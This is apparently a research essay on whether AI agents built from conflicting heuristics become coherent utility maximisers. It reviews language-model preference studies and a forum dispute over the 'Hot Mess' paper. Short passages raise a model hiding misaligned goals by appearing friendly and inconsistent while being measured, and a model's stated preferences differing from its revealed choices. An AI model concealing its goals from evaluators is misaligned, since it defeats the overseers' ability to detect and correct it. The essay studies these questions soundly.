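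The theorem's assumptions are a larger obstacle. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) requires all the individuals and the planner who acts for them to have expected-utility preferences. Patch 1 doesn't meet this requirement, because it is neutral between X and Y and between Y and Z but prefers X to Z. No utility function can give X and Y the same value, Y and Z the same value, and X more than Z. The theorem also assumes that the agent as a whole is coherent, so it shows what form a coherent bargain must take but not that incoherent parts will reach one.

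Later results relax some of Harsanyi's assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that his conclusion still holds approximately when the Pareto conditions nearly hold, but it keeps the expected-utility framework. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops the continuity and completeness axioms. For a finite group, the group's preferences still follow expected total utility, but each utility may be a matrix of numbers, and Harsanyi's conclusion is the special case where every matrix has one entry. An agent built from drives with incomplete preferences could therefore respect all of them without having a single scale of value.

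The theorem is also less informative about agents with many drives. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if the members' preferences are diverse enough, any expected-utility preference over the available options matches some weighted sum of their utilities. Some of the weights might have to be negative, which the second Pareto condition rules out. But even if we know that an agent with 200 varied drives maximises a weighted sum of them, we can predict little about which machine it will buy.

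### Would a patchwork agent refuse to change?

DragonGod argues in *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* that an agent built from many heuristics wouldn't want to become an expected-utility maximiser. Evolution and machine learning both search for whatever performs well, and he thinks the systems they produce acquire values that depend on context. Replacing those values with one fixed utility function would destroy most of what the system cares about, so by its own standards it should refuse. He asks whether the reader would take a pill to become an expected-utility maximiser, and says he certainly would not.

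The pill is an extreme case because it replaces everything at once. DragonGod said in the comments that he would happily take pills that edited particular values, such as a desire that kept interfering with goals he endorsed on reflection. The commenter he was answering thought this edit would make him more coherent, and asked where a long series of such edits would lead. It could lead close to a single utility function, or stop much earlier, once the remaining conflicts were too small to bother with.

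The same commenter argued that coherence could spread within an agent, because parts that work together advance their goal more efficiently than the other parts hinder it. Even a small group of cooperating parts might then win over the rest. DragonGod replied that the parts wouldn't add up to one utility function even if they cooperated, because each part's weight changes with the situation.

In the comments on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another commenter predicted that a sufficiently intelligent agent would refine its many rules into something more like a utility function, so as to get more of what it wants. DragonGod answered that this assumes what it sets out to prove. He is right about trade-offs, because an agent that has never settled how much quality is worth has no neutral standard for what counts as "more". But some losses don't depend on the trade-off. A full cycle leaves the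 machine-buyer with the same quality and $3 less, so a cost drive that counts every dollar would weigh against it and a quality drive would not weigh in its favor. An agent that could apply its drives to that comparison would have reason to stop cycling, even if it never decided how much quality is worth.

The most serious objection is that an agent happy with its own patches could still build a separate machine that maximises something, which is compatible with his conclusion about self-modification. DragonGod doubted that anyone knows how to design a capable maximiser, since people have so far obtained capable systems only by search. The commenter replied that one could always put a capable system inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best. This would be inefficient at first, but somebody determined enough could improve it. If so, patchwork agents' preferences about their own minds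 wouldn't determine what kinds of agents end up existing.

### Grace's doubt about reasons to reform

Grace has a more basic doubt, which is that an incoherent agent may have no reason to reform if it considered each of its losing trades worth making. In her example, a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, so it is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. The same reasoning applies to anything it can trade for money, so the creature is implicitly indifferent between almost everything. It can then count becoming either more or less coherent as an improvement.

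Grace noticed that slightly incoherent people don't seem to feel indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She asked for an explanation that would also cover unfamiliar AI minds. She also suspected that incoherence might sometimes stay within a limited region, and patches are one way this could happen. The machine buyer pays small fees to swap among three machines in a circle. If the buyer also has a patch against spending more than $1,000 a month, the circle doesn't weaken that patch, because nothing in the agent works out what its swaps imply about larger sums. The patch could then give the buyer a reason to stop swapping once the swaps had cost enough. But this works only because the agent doesn't draw all the conclusions that follow from its choices.

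### What it costs to check

Coherence arguments describe what an agent loses by being inconsistent, but they usually leave out the resources it would need to become consistent. Nuño Sempere objects to this omission. When he asks people to put numbers on how much they value things, their answers conflict. Producing better numbers takes so many resources that he now attempts it mainly for large projects and organisations, and he takes shortcuts even there. He suggests that intelligence might consist entirely of useful patches, with more powerful systems having more of them.

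Computer science makes the objection precise for beliefs. An agent with opinions about n yes-or-no claims may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which is about a million for 20 claims and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Cleverer methods can often avoid checking every combination. But as Dragonevskiy notes, citing a 1988 proof by Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, deciding whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

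Small groups are much easier to check. With 300 claims there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, and each group takes only a short calculation. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some group size.

An agent's beliefs can pass a coherence check when taken two at a time and fail when taken three at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each voted yes or no, and an agent gives a 90% chance to each of three claims, that Ann and Ben voted differently, that Ben and Cal did, and that Ann and Cal did. Any two of these claims can be true together, so the agent passes the check on every pair. But all three can't be true, because with only two ways to vote, at least two people must have voted the same way. A bettor who sells the agent a ticket on each claim for 90 cents, payable at $1 if the claim is true, collects $2.70 and pays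 out at most $2.

An agent that finds a conflict in its beliefs can repair it by moving its probabilities to the nearest coherent set. The agent that gave heads 60% and tails 70% would lower both by 15 points, to 45% and 55%. The sum of its squared errors then falls by 0.045 whichever way the coin lands, from 0.65 to 0.605 for heads and from 0.45 to 0.405 for tails. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof to show that such repairs reduce squared error in every possible outcome, even if the agent checks only small groups of beliefs.

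Lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers, though. When Dragonevskiy applied a similar adjustment to a language model's answers without retraining it, accuracy on statements and their negations rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. But accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, where the adjustment gave both wordings of a claim the same probability. Averaging can cause such a drop. If the model gives a true claim 55% in one wording and 20% in the other, averaging changes both to 37.5%, so both answers are now wrong instead of just the second.

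Averaging two answers makes sense when both are estimates of the same fact. Preferences are different, because two patches that give conflicting answers about a machine may not be estimating anything.

### Standards for agents with limited computing power

A lower standard than full coherence might still protect an agent. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one called logical induction, for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them every day. A real reasoner might reasonably give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 until it has done the calculation, although a perfectly coherent one would already be certain of every digit.

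Garrabrant and colleagues imagine traders who bet against the reasoner's probabilities, each following a strategy that a computer could work out reasonably quickly. The reasoner meets their standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It may contradict itself for a while and lose some bets, as long as it eventually corrects any error that a trader keeps exploiting. Its probabilities approach coherence in the long run.

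This standard suits a patchwork agent better than the axioms do, since it requires the agent to respond to exploitation but not to have anticipated every conflict. But the guarantee concerns the long run, so an agent could lose $10 million to one trader and still pass, as long as the losses eventually stopped growing. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow for practical use. It also deals with beliefs, so the machine-buyer couldn't use it to work out what a point of quality is worth.

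The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which ranks decision procedures by their expected value minus the cost of the thinking they require. Suppose a full valuation of the available machines leads to purchases worth $50 on average but uses $8 of computing, while a rule of thumb leads to purchases worth $45 and uses 10 cents of computing. The rule is better, at $44.90 against $42. If the purchases were worth ten times as much and the computing costs stayed the same, the full valuation would be better, at $492 against $449.90.

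An agent that follows this reasoning would use rules of thumb for small purchases and calculation for large ones, roughly as Sempere does. It might then value quality differently for small and large purchases, and a dealer might profit from the difference. The inconsistency would be part of the best available policy as long as removing it took more thought than the losses justified. But this argument only defends heuristics that serve a purpose, so somebody has to decide what the purchases are worth. In an agent made entirely of patches, that has to be the owner or designer.

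### When a repair pays

These costs suggest a break-even rule. A repair is worth making if

L × T > F + K × T,

where L is the expected loss that it prevents per period, T is the number of periods it will last, F is the one-off cost of finding the conflict and fixing it, and K is the cost per period of staying consistent, including extra computing, memory and any good trades that the agent now misses. If K is at least as large as L, the repair never pays.

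The machine-buyer loses 50 cents a day to a dealer who doesn't know its pattern. Suppose replacing its patches with a price per point costs $40, and using the price adds 10 cents a day in computing. The agent then saves 40 cents a day and breaks even after 100 days. If one owner runs 100,000 copies and can repair them all for a single payment of $40, the savings cover it in under two minutes. If every copy has to find and fix the problem itself, each still needs 100 days. Self-correction is therefore a much weaker source of consistency than central repair, unless the copies can share what they learn.

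The rule also favours small repairs when conflicts are few. Suppose a patch that blocks this circle costs $2 to add and 1 cent a day to run. It pays for itself in just over four days. Over 100 days the patch costs $3 and the general repair costs $50, so the general repair is cheaper only if it replaces at least 17 patches. An agent that trades in thousands of goods could meet that many conflicts in a morning, while one that deals in one kind of machine may never do so.

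An agent usually has to decide whether to act before it knows if a dealer will come. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is 5 cents a day. The general repair costs more than that per day to run, so it would never pay for itself, but the $2 patch would still do so in 50 days.

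## What language models' choices show

If the pressures described so far already act on AI systems, more capable models should choose more consistently than less capable ones. Researchers can test this with language models, because they come in many sizes and researchers can ask each one thousands of questions. The results depend a good deal on which kind of consistency the researchers measure.

### A utility function fitted to 500 outcomes

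In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported that more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of possible events, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, and required them to choose the one they preferred. The events included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

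They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. An outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ, and the model picks whichever outcome is ahead at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the better outcome about 76% of the time.

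The more capable the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about gambles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

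This is good evidence that large models' answers share a structure that small models' answers lack. However, averaging over the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model always picks whichever outcome comes first. Its average probability is 50% for every pair, so it looks indifferent, although its answers depend entirely on the order. Averaging is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but someone using the model gets an answer based on only one order.

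The fitted function also predicted free choices less well. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time.

In one respect, larger models may be less coherent. When the researchers offered $1,000 now or a different sum later, GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply over the first few months and more slowly afterwards. Hyperbolic curves fitted better as models grew. Discounting this way can make an agent change its mind. Suppose an agent divides any sum due in n months by 1 + 0.2n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, which it values at $958. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at $294 and $319, so it plans to wait for the larger one.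 But once the year has passed, it takes the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues always compared a delayed sum with an immediate one, so their data don't show whether a model would reverse itself.

### Noise around a single ranking

A model with one fixed ranking and some noise would occasionally contradict itself, which might fully explain the rare circular preferences in large models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers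 used four wordings of each question and both orders of the options.

Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let p(i, j) be the probability that the model picks i over j. If p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least ½, then

p(i, k) ≥ max(p(i, j), p(j, k)).

A single noisy ranking satisfies this if each item has a fixed score and each choice adds the same kind of random noise to both scores. How often i beats j then depends only on the gap between their scores. If i scores above j and j above k, the gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so i must beat k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. A model that picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time should therefore pick i over k at least 80% of the time.

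GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A few such inconsistencies could arise by chance in a limited sample, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how large they would be if each model had one ranking plus noise. The real inconsistencies were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant in every combination when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

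The test rules out only noise that is the same for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose outcome A has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have utilities of exactly 1 and 0. The model always picks B over C, but it picks A over B only 63% of the time and A over C 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to pick A over C every time, even though the averages form one ranking. Unequal noise can therefore explain some violations, but not a cycle of majority choices like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

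### How consistent rankings can produce a circle

Chawla and colleagues think the models have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Voting theorists have long known that majority preferences can form a cycle even if no voter's preferences do. The machines from the earlier sections show how this works. If an agent picks one of three rankings at random before each choice, the options it chooses most often in each pair can form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

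| Ranking, best first | X or Y? | Y or Z? | Z or X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, X | Y | Z | Z |
| X, Z, Y | X | Z | X |
| Y, X, Z | Y | Y | X |
| Majority | Y | Z | X |

The agent chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, each two-thirds of the time. The machine-buyer's choices formed the same cycle, and each of the three possible repairs to its preferences produced one of the three rankings.

How much money a dealer could take from such an agent depends on how often the agent changes rankings. If it picks a ranking afresh for each offer, it accepts two-thirds of the swaps, so a full cycle of three swaps takes 4.5 offers on average instead of three and still costs the agent $3. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it makes at most two swaps and then stops. Chawla and colleagues analysed single comparisons, so their results don't show which a language model does.

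To estimate the rankings, they fitted a statistical model with up to five of them. Ranking k has a weight πₖ, which is the probability that it governs a given choice. With probability αₖ the choice is then a coin toss, and otherwise the model picks i over j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the items' scores in that ranking. The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings,

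exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

Two equally common rankings count as 2, but two with weights of 90% and 10% count as only about 1.4.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

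The human figure comes from people who answered the same kind of dilemma online. Their most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, places doctors, executives and other high-status people near the top. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking on this task, which resembles the more common human one, but it has about three rankings of jokes. A model, like a nematode, can evidently be consistent about one kind of choice and not about another.

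The high counts may be unreliable. The 4.89 is close to the method's maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The 1.64 is also less reliable because the fitting procedure didn't converge properly. A model with a low count can still be inconsistent. Gemma 4 31B failed the transitivity test on the Moral Machine even though the fit found only one ranking, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain its violations.

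A model can also have several rankings because it is confused, not because it has competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the country's 19th largest city, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, almost level with New York, but 41st in its main one. No system of values explains this, but two patches might, if some contexts led the model to treat Denver as a major city and others did not.

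The researchers also checked the fit on pairs they had left out. A mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. This supports the mixture as a description of behaviour, but Chawla and colleagues say only that the models choose as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism. They also acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look the same.

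### Portfolios, prices and moral rankings

Choices about investments look more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and standard deviation. No model chose a portfolio that was worse on both measures. Their scores on a transitivity index, where 1 means perfectly transitive, ranged from 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 1.

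Buchanan and Foster could also describe much of each model's behaviour with one number, β, which measures its risk aversion. They value a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s at m − β(s² + m²). All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one has 14% and 30%. The riskier portfolio is worth more with the β of about 0.003 estimated for Qwen 3 8B (10.7 against 7.1), but less with the 0.011 estimated for Ministral 3 8B (1.9 against 4.8).

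The models did worse when irrelevant features of the menu changed. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one of the two letters used to label them. Adding a third portfolio that nobody should want also changed the relative odds of choosing the other two, much like the decoys in the starling experiments. On an index where 1 means the odds stay the same, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920 and didn't improve with model size. Llama 3.1 scored 0.920 with 8 billion parameters and 0.763 with 70 billion, and Qwen 3 scored 0.644 with 8 billion and 0.322 with 14 billion. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured an option rather than which one it favoured, so it would affect decisions only where the two were nearly equal.

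Prices provide a stricter test because the amounts must agree as well as the rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose room A costs $200 and room B costs $250. If a model estimates that the user would pay at most $260 for A and $330 for B, then A is worth $60 more than its price to the user, and B is worth $80 more. When asked how much B's price would have to change to make the rooms equally attractive, the model should answer that B's price would have to rise by $20. If it answers that B's price would have to fall, that answer favours A, while its earlier estimates favour B.

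The two methods gave results that differed by more than chance could explain in 42 to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and implied preferences for different offers in 2 to 12.5%. The models were usually more consistent when Ford and colleagues used one type of question to compare two offers directly and then through an intermediate offer. Similarly, the beliefs of Dragonevskiy's assistants were nearly coherent within a question format but not between formats.

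Ford and colleagues included some of 2026's newer models, which were somewhat more consistent, though not on every measure. The best single set of dollar values missed the hotel answers by 19 to 20% of the price for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 36% for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for Qwen 3.6 27B. The errors for flights and apartments were only 2 to 6%. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the most cases in which the two methods favoured different offers, 6 out of 48. The questions were about what somebody else would pay, so these inconsistencies are in the models' judgements of a user's preferences, not in any preferences of their own.

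The order of the options mattered most in moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. They switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer from the model's first token. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders.

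In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair in only eight of those sets. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second least bad after it.

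Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of rankings could explain the choices in only 13 of the 60 sets. Fitting a mixture is a different requirement from having a single majority ranking. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. In a mixture, rankings with x above y and y above z must then have a total weight of at least 80%, so the model must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its majority choices still fit the ranking x, y, z, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages. The voting example is the opposite case, in which a mixture fits perfectly but the majority choices form a cycle.

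This result makes it harder to accept that language models generally draw on several consistent rankings. The difference may come from how the researchers combined their data. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers from all the wordings and both orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Those four averaged rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging can make a patchwork agent look consistent even when its answers depend on the wording, and the same caution applies to the averaging in *Utility Engineering*.

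### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A capable system might also fail to pursue any goal reliably, even if its stated preferences are orderly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in the same way on every attempt or in different ways. The idea comes from a 2023 survey by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Some participants ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

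The 2026 experiments replace these impressions with a measurement. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average error splits into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

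Suppose a coding agent's program passes a given test with probability q. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error incoherence is therefore q. An agent that always fails the same 10 tests out of 100 has an error incoherence of 0, while one that fails each of the 100 tests a tenth of the time has an error incoherence of 0.9, even though both fail 10 tests on average.

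Error incoherence is different from violating the preference axioms. The machine-buyer makes the same circular swaps every time, so if its owner wanted it to keep Z, all of its error is bias and its error incoherence is 0. The stock forecasts in the betting study also combined stable answers with contradictory ones. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still have error incoherence. If it is indifferent between two routes and randomly takes each half the time, and the examiner counts one as wrong, its error incoherence is 0.5.

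Hägele and colleagues tested three models that were at the frontier in summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix real software bugs and pass automated tests. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

On all of these tasks, error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length and found more error incoherence in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same. But telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every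 model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts helped more, because it reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts. However, an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with another attempt.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Inconsistency increased most clearly with size in an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner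 than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### The dispute over the Hot Mess results

A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the paper's definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, but its errors would be tiny, so calling it incoherent is no reason to worry less about what it could do. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that good players of many games randomise on purpose, so their choices would also count as incoherent.

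One of the researchers behind the paper replied that the term "coherence" had confused readers and something like "consistency of errors across samples" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

According to the forum post, error incoherence does rise with task length, but the claims about model size are misleading. In four of five groups of questions, larger Gemma 3 models made errors that were more consistent. According to the post, the artificial task is also a poor guide to misaligned goals, because small networks missed the lowest point through lack of ability, not because they had a different goal.

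Another commenter thought the result for long tasks was trivial, since any system makes more mistakes on harder tasks. That doesn't make it trivial, because a system can make the same mistake every time, which would count as bias. The comparison within questions is more open to doubt. On some questions, a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments could lead to several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Matching the accuracy of the two halves doesn't rule this out.

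A defender of the paper argued that the measure gives weak evidence about misaligned goals. A very capable system with a wrong but stable goal should fail consistently, because it knows which action serves that goal and has little reason to vary it, so highly variable failures are some evidence against such a goal. The post's author replied that a model hiding its goals could still look friendly and inconsistent while people were measuring it.

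Some of the disagreement comes from the word "coherence" itself. One commenter distinguished relative coherence, meaning how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, from how much the agent can coordinate in total. Someone who reads a textbook superficially can solve new problems, but the new knowledge fits poorly with what they already know, so they become more capable but relatively less coherent. Another commenter pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent agent may gain more by using its abilities as they are than by making them consistent, and could still overpower a more coherent but less intelligent rival.

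### From consistent answers to an objective

Even if one utility function explained all of a model's answers, that would show only that the model could be represented as a maximiser on the questions researchers had asked. The model's ranking of outcomes might come from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. A model can reproduce widely shared opinions about which events are good without using them to decide what to do.

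Answers in one context may not carry over to another. GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked outright. In a patchwork agent, each answer comes from a different patch and neither has authority over the other, so there may be no sense in which the pairwise choices reveal its real values and the denial is just a trained response.

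Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity. The predictions improved with model size and came close to the accuracy of the fitted function itself. So large models represent something like the value of an outcome, but a network can store information without using it. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers tested whether the agent used its stored plan by changing that plan, and the agent followed the new one. A comparable test for language models would be to change an outcome's stored utility and check whether the model's choices and actions changed to match.

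Developers can also train a chosen preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model towards set levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched the targets. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. These results make it more likely that developers could give a model consistent preferences, at least over a limited range of choices.

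The choice studies all use separate questions with nothing at stake for the model, so they can't show whether it would apply one standard throughout a long task. SWE-bench involves longer work, but its tests fix the goal in advance, so the results measure how reliably an agent reaches that goal. A more direct test would be to have an agent book one person's travel for a year, then check whether its choices implied a single price per hour saved. If it paid $80 to save an hour on Monday but refused to pay $20 to save an hour on Friday, with nothing else to explain the difference, its consistent answers in the choice studies would be poor evidence of a single objective.
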